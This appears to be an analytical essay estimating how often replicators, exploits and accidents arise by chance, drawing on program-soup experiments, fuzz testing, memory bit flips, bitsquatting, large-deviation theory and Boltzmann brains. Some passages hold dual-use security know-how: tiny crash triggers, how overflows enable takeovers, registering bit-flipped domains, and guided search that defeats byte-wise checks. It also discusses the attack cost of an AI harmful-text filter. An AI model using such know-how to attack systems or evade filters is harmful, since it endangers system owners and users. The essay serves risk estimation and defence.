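| Random bytes, in the proportions that soups write shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

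Knierim and colleagues reasonably conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators, but random methods beat interaction only with help from someone who knows the language. For example, supplying the value 64 makes it easier to set the two heads exactly one tape apart. Under the fair-coin measure, the interacting soup finds a replicator six times faster than fresh random strings do, and nearly 90 times faster than a soup whose bytes only mutate, at a rate of 1% per step.

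A factor of six changes the estimate by less than three bits, whereas changing the measure from the first row of the table to the last changes it by more than eight. Interaction matters much more for whether a replicator spreads, because a program that never interacts with another tape can't take over a soup. When the team cancelled interactions that combined too many previously copied fragments, replicators still appeared but no longer took over, which confirmed that appearing and spreading are separate steps.

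Their rates cannot be applied directly to the 2024 runs. The 5 million programs in the table correspond to an average of 2.5 million interactions. A soup of the 2024 size would reach that number in about 38 epochs, but most of the 2024 soups had not changed after 16,000 epochs. The newer experiments mainly used a version of BFF with a single copy instruction that also moves the read head, which may make copying easier. The new test also counts replicators that soon die out.

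### The size of the seed

One replicator per 29 million random tapes is the probability of a fixed pattern of about 25 bits. A whole tape has 512 bits, so an estimate based on the chance of generating one specific 64-byte replicator would be too low by nearly 147 orders of magnitude. The observed rate includes only replicators that work from the start, and in some languages the first seed is much smaller than a working replicator.

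The clearest case is a version of the language Forth that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested, in which a single byte can copy itself to the first position of the neighbouring tape. About one random tape in 256 begins with that byte, so a soup of 131,000 tapes starts with some 500 of them. Programs that copy the whole tape soon develop from this one-byte replicator, and nearly all of the 1,000 runs changed within 1,000 epochs. The instruction set of the Intel 8080 processor, run on a long tape shared by all programs, produced replicators that always seemed to consist of a repeated two-byte string. A given two-byte string is expected to appear about once in 65,536 random bytes.

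In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled 524,288 tapes with 32 random bytes each and ran them as code for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. The first replicators to dominate repeated one pair of instructions along nearly the whole tape, and each pair copied two bytes. The expected number of copies of one exact tape of this kind in the initial state is about 5 × 10^-72. Many variants exist, but a structure this regular almost certainly grew from shorter pieces. A second kind of replicator later replaced the first. It uses a built-in instruction that copies a block of memory, and its working core can be as small as four bytes, which leaves most of the tape free for other code.

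The experiment also rewarded programs for using that space to compute. Each of 32 regions of the soup had its own polynomial, and a program that computed it correctly on three test inputs became up to about three times as likely to interact. Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and compute. In 2,000 runs, they solved the quadratic tasks about 50% to 60% of the time and the cubic ones 4% to 7% of the time. Some programs skipped the copying step during tests, where it would have wasted running time. They did this by using a processor register that is always zero during an interaction but usually isn't during a test.

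If a large structure can arise only by growing from a seed, n in the expected count is the size of the seed, M is the number of different seeds of that size, and q is the chance that a seed survives, spreads and develops into the structure. The planted BFF replicator had a 22% chance of taking over. The finished structure's size matters only indirectly, because growing something large may take many further steps that could fail.

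The number of trials also changes. A BFF soup starts with about 131,000 tapes, but 16,000 epochs involve about a billion interactions, each of which can write two new strings. Counting only the initial state would miss nearly all the opportunities for a seed to form. But the later strings aren't independent random draws, so multiplying their number by 2^-n gives only a rough guide.

A seed replicator does not automatically evolve into a more complex program. C G and colleagues let populations evolve from each of their 914 Avida replicators, which fell into two families with different copying methods. One family grew longer programs and evolved new abilities, such as simple logical operations, while the other almost never did. In the Z80 experiment, populations that worked on one task in isolation solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, even though each population was 32 times larger than a region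 in the main experiment. Solving harder tasks required partial solutions from other regions.

### Rules under which nothing grows

Whether a small seed exists depends on the rules. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can carry out any computation, and replicators exist in it. When the researchers planted one, its copies often took over the soup. But no replicator appeared from a random start, even after billions of executions.

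The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write has 60 bytes. They then designed a variant of the language that allows a 25-byte replicator, but still none appeared. The expected count of that 25-byte program in 131,000 random tapes is about 10^-55. This doesn't settle how likely any replicator was to appear, because nobody has counted the others that might work, and in Avida the other replicators made an enormous difference to the odds. The researchers think that length is critical but probably not the only factor. Their Forth experiments support this. The instruction set that worked well with separate tapes produced no replicators on one long shared tape, although a hand-written replicator spread there easily.

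Small changes to the language can also lengthen the seed. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the Z80's block-copy instruction and two related instructions, replicators with a different mechanism eventually took over, but much more slowly. These replicators had to build their own loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time. The standard example has 11 bytes, 56 bits more than the four-byte block-copy version. Conversely, Adami and LaBar point out that replicators would be very easy to find if one letter of Avida's language meant "replicate the entire sequence".

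Some rules exclude replicators altogether. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a one-dimensional grid world that can run any computation but can't sustain non-trivial self-replication. Movable heads do the computing and mark the cells they visit. A head stops permanently when it comes near another head or enters a cell that another has marked, so heads can never pass information to each other. M is therefore zero for replicators of every size, however large the grid or long the wait. This shows that a system's ability to run any computation doesn't guarantee that a random start could produce a replicator.

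### Replication is not yet an attack

A replicator is an attack only if it disrupts an agent or its computer, for instance by copying itself over the agent's program. A replicator that fills only unused memory is harmless. Whether a replicator can disrupt an agent depends on where the agent is stored and where the system allows other programs to write.

In a BFF soup, the agent would have almost no protection. Suppose its program occupies one tape in a soup that replicators have already taken over. In half of its pairings the program is on the right, and a working replicator on the left overwrites it whatever it contains. In the other half its own code runs first, and it survives if that code always ends the run before the replicator's code begins. A program that does this has about a 1/2 chance of being overwritten per pairing. Letting the run continue raises that chance to at most 1, so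 it at most doubles the risk in any one pairing. Over ten pairings, even a program that always ends the run has only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving, so both kinds of program are almost certain to be lost.

On a computer that prevents programs from writing to each other's memory, the same replicators could not alter the agent this way, however many there were. They would need to exploit a flaw in that protection or in the agent's own program, and the bits needed for the exploit would add to the size of the seed. An exploit that does its damage directly doesn't need to replicate, so its size may be unrelated to the size of the smallest replicator.

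## Random inputs and memory errors in ordinary software

Ordinary software can be used to measure how small an exploit can be. Programs constantly receive unchecked input, and they run on memory chips that occasionally change a stored bit. Both provide random trials, and researchers have counted the results.

### Random characters as input

The first count of crashes caused by random input began after a researcher connected to a computer from home over a telephone line during a storm. Rain added stray characters to the signal, and programs at the other end kept crashing. The crashes were surprising because basic programs are supposed to reject meaningless input and keep running.

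Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, followed up the accident with an experiment. They wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard utilities, including text editors, compilers and mail programs. Most of the utilities ran on six versions of the UNIX operating system. There were twelve kinds of random stream, which were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long, with or without unprintable characters, and with or without zero bytes. They counted a program as failing if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether the other programs gave correct output.

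Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed, depending on the system. The lowest figure, 12 of 49, came from a commercial version that IBM had tested before release. The chance that one short random input makes a program fail must be much lower, because each program received several hundred thousand characters.

The group has repeated the experiment several times. *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) reports that over 40% of the basic programs failed on the worst system, although no network service crashed. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), Miller, Zhang and Heymann ran the test again on three modern systems and compared the results with the earlier ones.

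| System and year of test | Utilities that crashed or hung |
|---|---|
| Six versions of UNIX, first study | 24.5% to 33.3% |
| Linux, 1995 | 9% |
| macOS, 2006 | 7% |
| Linux, 2020 | 9 of 74 (12%) |
| macOS, 2020 | 12 of 76 (16%) |
| FreeBSD, 2020 | 15 of 78 (19%) |

The rise since 1995 is partly due to larger test inputs. The 2020 inputs ran to about 100 million characters, and nine utilities failed only on inputs larger than the old maximum of 100,000. Three of the nine were on Linux. Without them, the Linux failure rate is 6 of 74, or 8%, about the same as in 1995. Some of the flaws had been in the code since 1994, and nobody had removed them in about 25 years of ordinary use.

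Some triggers were only one byte long. The utility bison hung on a file that contained a single carriage return, and the utility look hung on any file that began with a zero byte. A random byte has one chance in 256 of being zero, so the flaw in look has an 8-bit trigger. Since only the first byte matters, a file of a hundred million random bytes is no more likely to trigger this flaw than a file of one random byte.

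The chance that random input crashes a program depends heavily on how many strings can cause a crash. In the 1989 tests, random input crashed csh, a program that reads typed commands, with a string of five printable characters. There are 95 printable characters, so specifying five takes about 33 bits, and a given five-character string has an expected count of only 0.000013 in a stream of 100,000 characters. The test found a crash because many other strings would also have caused it. Only about three of the characters had a special role, and specifying three takes about 20 bits. After seeing the crash, the researchers wrote a variant by hand that made most versions of csh hang.

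### From a crash to a takeover

The fuzz studies counted only crashes and hangs, but people who worry about exploits usually have a takeover in mind, where the input controls what the computer does next. A crash only stops the program, though that is already an attack if the program was controlling a valve, because it leaves the valve without a controller.

The same flaw can allow both a crash from random input and a deliberate break-in. Many of the crashes came from code that copied input into a fixed space without checking its length. The worm that disrupted the Internet in 1988 broke into computers through a routine with this defect, and random characters crashed two utilities through the same routine. In ul, a utility that underlines text, a stray write changed the program's own code, but the program only crashed. Other failures give an attacker no obvious way to take control. Miller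 and colleagues tested 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, a language designed to prevent such memory errors, and three of them hung. One of the three was just slow and would have needed about 155 hours to process a line of 93 million characters.

A takeover is rarer than a crash because more bits have to be right. Suppose a program receives a billion random inputs a day, and a particular 16-bit value in a fixed position crashes it. An input that takes over the program must contain that value followed by a payload, which determines what happens next. The table compares a specific 200-bit (25-byte) payload with two much shorter ones, which only have to specify the location of a harmful routine already in the program.

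| What has to be right | Bits | Expected number per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger alone | 16 | 15,259 | 5.7 seconds |
| The trigger and a 16-bit location | 32 | 0.23 | 4.3 days |
| The trigger and a 32-bit location | 48 | 3.6 × 10^-6 | 770 years |
| The trigger and a 200-bit payload | 216 | 9.5 × 10^-57 | 3 × 10^53 years |

The program crashes about every six seconds, and the 200-bit payload never appears by chance. If that payload were the only way to take the program over, the argument that attackers are too complex to arise by chance would apply to takeovers too. That argument can't be relied on because of the case in the second row. A small controller may have 16-bit memory addresses and a routine for opening the valve, and random errors would then take days to reach that routine.

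At 15,259 crashes a day, there would be about one takeover a year if one random payload in 5.6 million were harmful. The harmful share varies from program to program, so no standard factor converts a crash rate into a takeover rate.

### A flaw in a very small computer

Large programs contain many mistakes. *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?* (Johnson, 2021) tests whether a sufficiently simple computer would have no exploits, using a universal Turing machine, which is generally considered the simplest model of a general-purpose computer. A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal one can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine.

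Johnson examined a design the computer scientist Marvin Minsky published in 1967. Its tape holds the imitated machine's program and the user's data side by side. The data should consist of 0s and 1s, and the machine uses the letters A and B as temporary marks to keep its place. If the data already contain these letters, the head can lose its place and end up in the user's part of the tape. In Johnson's example, by the third cycle the machine is running a program hidden in the data. Nearly every program the machine could imitate appears to be vulnerable.

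The hidden program in the example has two rules, and the whole input takes up 21 symbols from an alphabet of eight, or 63 bits. The input must sit next to the head, so each random tape gives one trial. At a billion tapes a day, this exact input would take about 25 million years to appear. If any two-rule program would work, the input would need to match only roughly 49 bits, which would take about 1,500 years.

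These figures assume that the random tape can contain all eight symbols. If it can contain only 0s and 1s, the probability is zero. Johnson's first suggested remedy is to have the machine check, before it starts, that the tape contains only 0s and 1s. This check removes the exploit, but it reduces the risk only if the random tape can contain other symbols.

The result suggests that complexity is not the sole cause of insecure computers. Minsky's machine is about as simple as a general-purpose computer can be, yet it allowed behaviour that nobody intended. Minsky defined many of its rules only by a general convention. About 70 of them are unnecessary, and the exploit uses nearly 30 of those.

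The flaw in Minsky's machine is weak evidence about small machines in general. Minsky wasn't trying to make the design secure, and Johnson chose it because it is well known and easy to explain. Even if Johnson had picked it at random, one flawed machine would be evidence only against the possibility that fewer than about 5% of small machines have such flaws. Johnson presents the wider conclusion as speculation and writes that the flaw "has no real-world implications". The flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2021-32471*, repeats this remark.

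*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) claims more broadly that any system capable of universal computation can host a program that generates an endless series of vulnerabilities. This holds even in a language that prevents memory errors, because a program in it can still produce other kinds of flaws. But an infinite list of exploits can have a tiny total probability. If a system had exactly one exploit of each length from 101 bits upwards, the probability that a random input begins with one of them would be at most 2^-100.

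### Flipped bits in memory

The shortest possible exploit is a single flipped bit, such as the one that breaks Dullien's password server, and hardware errors flip bits even without an attacker. Schroeder and Pinheiro (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, analysed two and a half years of memory errors in Google's servers. They found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit of memory, far more than previously reported. That is about 1,800 to 5,000 errors a year for a one-gigabyte module.

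However, only a little over 8% of the modules had any error in a given year. If errors struck independently, an average of 1,800 per module would mean that practically every module had at least one. Most errors must therefore come from a small number of faulty modules, which averaged more than 20,000 errors a year each. Later data also point to faulty hardware. On the supercomputer Jaguar, at least 70% of memory faults were permanent, so the same damaged spot could produce errors repeatedly. On a cluster of thousands of servers, taking faulty pages of memory out of use cut the error rate by 67%.

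Clustering greatly reduces the chance that an error hits one critical bit. If a million one-gigabyte modules each have a single bit whose flip would let an attacker in, and each module has 1,800 errors a year spread randomly over its 8.6 billion bits, the expected number of errors that hit a critical bit is about 0.2 a year. If instead 8% of the modules have one bad bit each and the rest have none, there are only 80,000 independent chances to hit a critical bit, and the probability that any module is hit is about 9 in a million. The first figure is more than 20,000 times the second. Real faults often damage a whole row or column of a chip, so the true figure would lie somewhere between the two.

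Many bit flips also have no effect. Servers usually have error-correcting memory, which repairs a single flipped bit before any program reads it, but most phones and home computers don't. Even an uncorrected flip may occur in memory that no program will read again.

### Misdirected web requests

Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, found a way to count bit flips that had an effect. To visit a website, a device looks up the site's name and receives a numerical address. If a bit of the stored name flips before the lookup, the device looks up a different name. There are 72 ways to flip one bit in the nine letters of "microsoft". By a direct count, 43 of them give another permissible name, nine only change a letter's case, which the lookup ignores, and 20 give names that no website can have.

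In *Bitsquatting* (2011), Dinaburg describes registering 30 domain names, including mic2osoft.com, that each differed from a popular name by one bit. He logged the requests that arrived. *The landscape of domain name typosquatting* (2016) reports 52,317 requests from 12,949 different Internet addresses over eight months, or about 54 new addresses a day.

The flips probably didn't happen in transit. According to slides from Cisco (2013), Duane Wessels of Verisign showed in a follow-up that the lookup traffic was not the source, because its checksums catch such errors. That leaves the memory of the machines that send, store or answer the requests. Schultz notes in *Examining the Bitsquatting Attack Surface* that Dinaburg's logs also contained flips outside the names, in the field for the type of record requested.

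Dinaburg estimated that Internet devices suffer about 600,000 memory errors a day, most of them useless to a remote attacker. If each new address represents one error, roughly one error in 11,000 led a device to one of his 30 domain names. This is a crude estimate of q, the chance that a flip takes effect, because one error can misdirect many devices and the daily total is a guess.

If nobody owns the neighbouring name, the lookup fails and the user sees an error. A misdirected request can do harm only if someone has registered the name and set up a server to answer it. Dinaburg's server only kept a log, but a hostile owner could have sent back a false page or a malicious program. Only one bit of this attack is random, because a person supplied everything else in advance. To produce the same attack, chance alone would have to produce the server too, which would take far more than one random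 bit.

A world model that includes random flips but no people would therefore assign this attack a probability of practically zero. But when one registrant holds 30 names, misdirected requests arrive from dozens of new addresses every day, even though the hardware's error rate is the same. A company can remove part of the risk by registering the neighbouring names itself, since each name has only a few dozen neighbours.

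### Bounding an event that nobody has seen

Dinaburg had thousands of requests to count, but a tester who is looking for takeovers usually has none. A clean record still says something. Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability p of causing the event, and that trials are independent. The probability that n trials all pass without it is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that remains plausible, set this equal to 0.05:

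(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. If p were any larger, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. This is called the rule of three, and it also gives the earlier bound of one in two billion on rival-producing soups in Life. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A billion clean trials thus put p below 3 × 10^-9 with 95% confidence. They rule out a single trigger of 28 bits or fewer, but provide almost no evidence about a 40-bit trigger. The bound is also weak if the program will run for much longer than the test. At a billion inputs a day, one clean day is compatible with about 1,100 events in the following year. To lower that bound to 0.01 events a year, the tester would need about 300 years of clean trials at the same pace.

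Such a test is useful because it covers every short trigger that the random inputs could contain, including those no one has thought of, so nobody has to list the dangerous patterns. The calculation for the 200-bit payload gives probabilities too small for any test to measure, but it holds only if there are no easier payloads.

The rule of three uses nothing but the number of trials. A tester usually knows more, such as which parts of the program each input exercised. If new behaviour keeps turning up, there is probably more to come, and some of it may be harmful. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to use this information during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Their estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

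(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Since the observations are independent, any of them could equally well have come last. The last one would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record. The share of observations whose kind appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. For example, if 25 kinds of behaviour have each occurred once in 10,000 tests, the estimate is 0.25%.

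Ecologists use the formula to estimate how many species they have missed. Marcel Böhme brought it to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats a program's behaviours as species and each test input as a sample. The residual risk is the probability that the next input will reveal a bug when none has appeared so far. A bug that has never appeared is itself a new kind of behaviour, so the residual risk can't exceed the probability of seeing something new. This bound holds only if the tester's instruments register the bug as new behaviour. If they record only which code ran, they can miss a bug that depends on one special value in code that earlier inputs have already run.

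The estimate can also be much too high. In ecology, an observation is usually of one animal, but one test input can run a thousand pieces of code for the first time. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program whose hundredth test enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing formula gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Their method instead counts the tests that run at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the method's median error in estimating the chance of new behaviour was a fifth of the Good-Turing formula's.

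If no behaviour has occurred exactly once, both formulas give zero, although the rule of three still allows a probability of up to 3/n. A zero means the tests have stopped finding new behaviours that are common, but it doesn't show whether the probability of a takeover is 10^-12 or 10^-57.

### When earlier results guide the search

All these methods assume that each trial is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzing tools break this assumption by design. They keep any input that reaches new code, make small changes to it and try again, so each trial depends on what earlier trials found.

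This can make an impractical search practical. Suppose a flaw lies behind a check for one particular value of four bytes. Independent random inputs need about 4.3 billion attempts on average to pass it. But if the program compares one byte at a time and the tool can detect how far each comparison got, the tool can find the first byte, keep it and move on to the second. Each byte takes about 256 random attempts, and these add up instead of multiplying as they do in blind search, so all four bytes take about 1,024. Under the same favourable conditions, the 25-byte payload from the earlier table would take about 6,400 attempts.

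A run without errors is also weaker evidence when the search is guided. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the tool collects inputs that come closer to it, so a million early trials without an error may be a poor guide to the next million. In 2018 Böhme reported good estimates even for AFL, a widely used guided tool, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* later found that methods designed for unguided testing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in guided campaigns. An engineer who relied on those methods might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

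The Good-Turing estimate therefore tends to overstate the residual risk when trials are independent, which wastes testing time, but it can understate the risk when the search is guided. A bound from random inputs, however many were tried, doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each attempt or to an agent that searches for flaws itself.

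## Random noise in physical systems

Heat, vibration and electrical interference constantly disturb physical machines at random. Most of these disturbances do no harm because a spring, a thermostat or a control circuit returns the machine to its normal state. An accident happens when many disturbances push the machine the same way before it can recover. Large-deviation theory, a branch of probability theory, estimates how rare such runs are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the disturbances come from surroundings whose initial state nobody knows, so the chance of an accident again depends on a random initial state.

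### A valve held near its safe setting

Suppose a controller keeps a valve near its safe setting, and let x be the valve's distance from that setting. A standard model of its motion is

dx = −x dt + √e dW

The first term pulls the valve back, and pulls harder the further it has strayed. The second term adds random shocks. W is Brownian motion, the running total of a great many tiny independent kicks, and e is the strength of the noise. (The letter e here is not the number 2.718; exp stands for powers of that number.)

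In the long run the valve's position follows a bell curve with variance e/2, so the chance of finding it near a distance a falls roughly as exp(−a²/e). If trouble starts at a = 1, a noise strength of e = 0.1 gives exp(−10), or about 5 × 10^-5. Halving the noise strength to 0.05 squares that probability, giving exp(−20), or about 2 × 10^-9.

These figures leave out a prefactor, a multiplier that changes much more slowly than the exponential. The exact chances of finding the valve beyond 1 are 3.9 × 10^-6 and 1.3 × 10^-10, so the rough figures are 12 and 16 times too high. Yan (2026) warns in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* that at moderate noise the missing prefactor is usually the main reason such estimates disagree with experiments.

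The average wait for an accident grows roughly as exp(a²/e). If the valve takes about a second to recover from a nudge, the wait is about six hours at the higher noise level and 15 years at the lower one.

### The cheapest push

To interpret the exponent a²/e, suppose that a hand, rather than noise, moves the valve, pushing with a strength u that may vary over time. The chance that random shocks reproduce a push u for a short time t is roughly exp(−u²t/2e). Shocks in different intervals are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add. The chance that the noise reproduces the whole series of pushes is therefore about exp(−C/e), where C is half the integral of u² over time.

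Many sequences of pushes can take the valve to 1, and those with a smaller action are more probable. When the noise is weak, the sequence with the smallest action is so much more probable than the rest that its action alone sets the exponent. In that sequence, the push is always twice the valve's current distance from safety. Half of it cancels the pull, and the other half moves the valve outwards at the speed at which it would normally return. The total action is a², which reproduces exp(−a²/e). Moving the valve at constant speed requires at least about 8% more action. Forcing it out within a tenth of a time unit requires 5.5 times as much, and at a noise strength of 0.1 the chance of this is only about 10^-24.

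The route with the lowest action is the most likely single route, but most transitions may follow other routes if many have only slightly higher action. Suppose one route has an action of 1 and a thousand others have an action of 1.5 each. At a noise strength of 0.05, the lowest-action route is about 22 times as likely as all the others together. At 0.1, the thousand others are together about seven times as likely as the lowest-action route. The number of routes plays the same role here as M, the number of dangerous patterns. Yan mentions a real example in the onset of turbulence in a fluid between two moving plates, where the rare transitions that researchers observe don't follow the lowest-action path.

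The formula assumes smooth, bell-curve shocks, but some noise arrives in separate hits. If particles strike a chip ten times an hour on average, the chance of 40 or more strikes in one hour is about 7 × 10^-13. A bell curve with the same average and spread gives about 10^-21, which underestimates the risk by a factor of several hundred million.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

A person can deliberately apply the push that requires the least effort. In *Adversarial attacks and optimal control*, Jan Kirchner, who writes about AI safety, uses this to argue that as protection improves, the chance of an accident falls exponentially while the difficulty of a deliberate attack rises only linearly.

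Kirchner's main example is a firm that buys and resells houses. Suppose each deal has a 10% chance of losing money, independently of the others. The chance that every deal loses money is 10^-10 for ten deals and 10^-20 for twenty. He measures how hard this failure is to cause by its surprise, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. The surprise is 23 nats for ten deals and 46 for twenty. Doubling the number of deals squares the chance of total failure but only doubles the surprise that an attacker must supply. Here the attackers are sellers who know which houses are overpriced, so the bad deals no longer arrive at random.

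Kirchner applies the same measure to a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained to catch harmful text. He reports that the filter and further training cut the rate of harmful output from 2.5% to 0.002%. Random failures became 1,250 times rarer, but the surprise rose less than threefold, from 3.7 to 10.8 nats.

The argument assumes that surprise is a fair measure of an attacker's difficulty. The valve shows that this depends on how the protection works:

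| Change to the valve | Chance of an accident, without prefactor | Cost of the cheapest push |
|---|---|---|
| None (noise strength 0.1, trouble at 1) | 5 × 10^-5 | 1 |
| Halve the noise | 2 × 10^-9 | 1 |
| Double the pull towards safety | 2 × 10^-9 | 2 |
| Move the trouble point from 1 to 2 | 4 × 10^-18 | 4 |

Halving the noise and doubling the pull both double the surprise, from 10 to 20 nats. But a person who turns the valve by hand doesn't depend on the noise, so reducing it doesn't make the attack harder. A stronger pull does make the attack harder, in exact proportion to the surprise, as Kirchner predicts. His conclusion is therefore too optimistic for protection that works by reducing noise.

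It can be too pessimistic about an attacker with limited strength. An attacker who can push with a force of at most 1 never gets the valve to 1, because the pull there is equally strong. One who can push with a force of 1.1 gets it there in about 2.4 time units by pushing steadily. If the engineer doubles the pull, neither can do it. For such attackers, the task changes abruptly from possible to impossible as the pull increases, rather than becoming linearly harder.

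The attacker must also know which push to make. The valve moves along a single line, so there is little to learn. An attacker with no knowledge or feedback can only push at random, and so faces the same exponential odds as the noise. The linear rise depends on prior knowledge or the kind of feedback that guides modern fuzzing tools.

Noise and attackers may also be able to reach different parts of a system. Yan shows that if noise can't act on a part directly, that part can't make direct random movements. If a person can still reach that part, a tiny chance of an accident doesn't mean an attack is unlikely. Conversely, heat may easily disturb a valve in a locked room that an outsider can't touch.

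The exponential fall in accidents requires the random failures to be independent. A collapse in house prices, for example, can ruin twenty deals as easily as ten. If the valve's noise strength is normally 0.05 but rises to 1 for one second in every million, those noisy seconds contribute about 4 × 10^-7 to the chance of an accident. That is nearly 200 times the contribution of all the quiet seconds, so reducing the noise further during the quiet seconds would barely change the total chance.

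A failure with a random probability of 10^-20 has a surprise of 46 nats, or about 66 bits. Where the assumptions hold, an attacker who knows the target and controls its input may therefore need to choose only eight or nine bytes to cause it. Kirchner notes that surprise is easiest to interpret as information when everything passes through a single channel that the defender can restrict.

### Entropy as a price

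Heat disturbs every machine, and at thermal equilibrium the probability of a disturbance can be calculated from entropy. Ludwig Boltzmann defined the entropy of a condition as k log W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the condition and k is Boltzmann's constant. At equilibrium, an isolated system is equally likely to be in any arrangement with the same energy. A condition whose entropy is lower by S than at equilibrium has fewer arrangements by a factor of exp(−S/k), so its probability is roughly exp(−S/k). Dividing S/k by 0.69 gives the number of fair coin flips that would all have to land heads for an equally unlikely result.

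S must be the entropy of the whole system. In *Can the universe afford inflation?*, Albrecht and Sorbo illustrate this with a box of radiation at room temperature. All the radiation in one cubic centimetre of the box might by chance crowd into a cubic millimetre, or all the radiation in two cubic centimetres might. The cubic millimetre has more entropy in the second case, but the box as a whole has less because more of it has left equilibrium, so the first case is more probable by a factor of about exp(5 × 10^8).

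A memory bit is a far smaller system. Suppose it can flip only by crossing an energy barrier of 60 kT, where kT is the typical energy of a thermal kick at temperature T. To supply this energy, the surroundings must lose 60k of entropy, which has a probability of exp(−60), or about 9 × 10^-27. If the bit gets a billion such chances to flip each second, it flips about once in 3.6 billion years, and a gigabyte of such bits has one flip every five months. With a barrier of 40 kT, the gigabyte would have 36 flips a second. Other faults also cause errors in real chips, so heat alone gives only a lower limit on their error rate.

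The closest case physicists have studied to an attacker forming from heat is a Boltzmann brain, an observer that assembles by chance from a system in equilibrium, complete with false memories. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates the probability of one forming in the distant future of our universe, when little will remain except extremely faint radiation. He assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter. The heat has to supply the energy of all that mass, nearly a billion electronvolts per particle, at a temperature equivalent to about 10^-33 electronvolts. The entropy therefore has to fall by about 10^66 k.

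The low temperature accounts for most of that number. If the atoms were already present and putting each in place lowered the entropy by, say, 10k, the total fall would be only about 6 × 10^24 k. The exponent for the same brain would then be smaller by 41 orders of magnitude.

A fluctuation that produces a whole ordered universe requires a far larger drop in entropy. Albrecht and Sorbo estimate the entropy of the early universe at about 10^85 k, and that of the equilibrium our universe is approaching at about 10^122 k. A fluctuation from that equilibrium back to the early universe would lower the entropy by nearly 10^122 k. They also consider an estimate in which the young universe is a local disturbance and the rest stays at equilibrium, which gives a drop of about 3 × 10^103 k.

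| Fluctuation | Fall in entropy, in units of k | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| One bit crosses a 60 kT barrier | 60 | 9 × 10^-27 per attempt |
| Minimal brain in a cold, empty universe | 10^66 | exp(−10^66) |
| Early universe, as a local disturbance | 3 × 10^103 | exp(−3 × 10^103) |
| Early universe, with everything out of equilibrium | 10^122 | exp(−10^122) |

### Why components beat wholes

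Boltzmann once suggested that our part of the universe might be a huge fluctuation in a cosmos otherwise at equilibrium. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw. A fluctuation that produces a mathematical physicist will almost always leave the surroundings as disordered as that person's existence allows, because any unnecessary order makes the fluctuation rarer. A brain alone is therefore far more probable than a brain with a planet, and a planet is far more probable than a galaxy.

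A lone brain in space would die at once, but *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* points out that a brain with a life-support system is still exponentially more probable than a whole cosmic history. The same is true of an attacker that forms by chance with whatever shielding it needs. If a single flipped bit can open the valve, however, that flip is more probable than the attacker, because it is a smaller fluctuation.

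Carroll argues that, starting from equilibrium, a brain is more likely to form directly by chance than through evolution. Evolution needs an environment far from equilibrium, such as a planet warmed by a star. Chance would have to produce that environment first, which is less likely than producing the brain alone.

The reply fails if a small seed can grow into an ordered world. The universe we see may have grown this way from a tiny region through inflation, a brief burst of extremely fast expansion. *Decoherent histories approach to the cosmological measure problem* (2016) concludes that if restarting inflation takes less energy than a brain contains, most brains will have evolved in the ordinary way.

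Physicists disagree about how to measure the fall in entropy needed to form the seed. When Albrecht and Sorbo treat the inflating region as a local disturbance, the fall is about 10^66 k. That is too close to the figure for Carroll's one-gram brain to say which is more likely, but well below the 10^69 k or so for a brain of human weight. They also discuss a calculation by Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, who count the inflating region as the entire universe. The fall is then nearly 10^122 k, which makes inflation far less likely than either brain. Albrecht and Sorbo's own calculation favours inflation, but they acknowledge that the rival method has a strong theoretical basis. As with the replicators in random soups, the estimate depends on the size of the smallest seed.

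### When a world model predicts too many brains

The expected number of Boltzmann brains depends on how long the universe lasts, as well as on the exp(−10^66) probability that one forms at a given place and moment. Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each the size of the region we can observe. One lasts about 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our own. It has only about 10^96 combinations of places and moments, so its expected number of Boltzmann brains is practically zero. The other lasts about exp(10^122) seconds, and its expected number is also about exp(10^122), because subtracting 10^66 from the exponent makes no visible difference. Ordinary observers number at most 10^124 in either universe, even on Carroll's most generous assumption.

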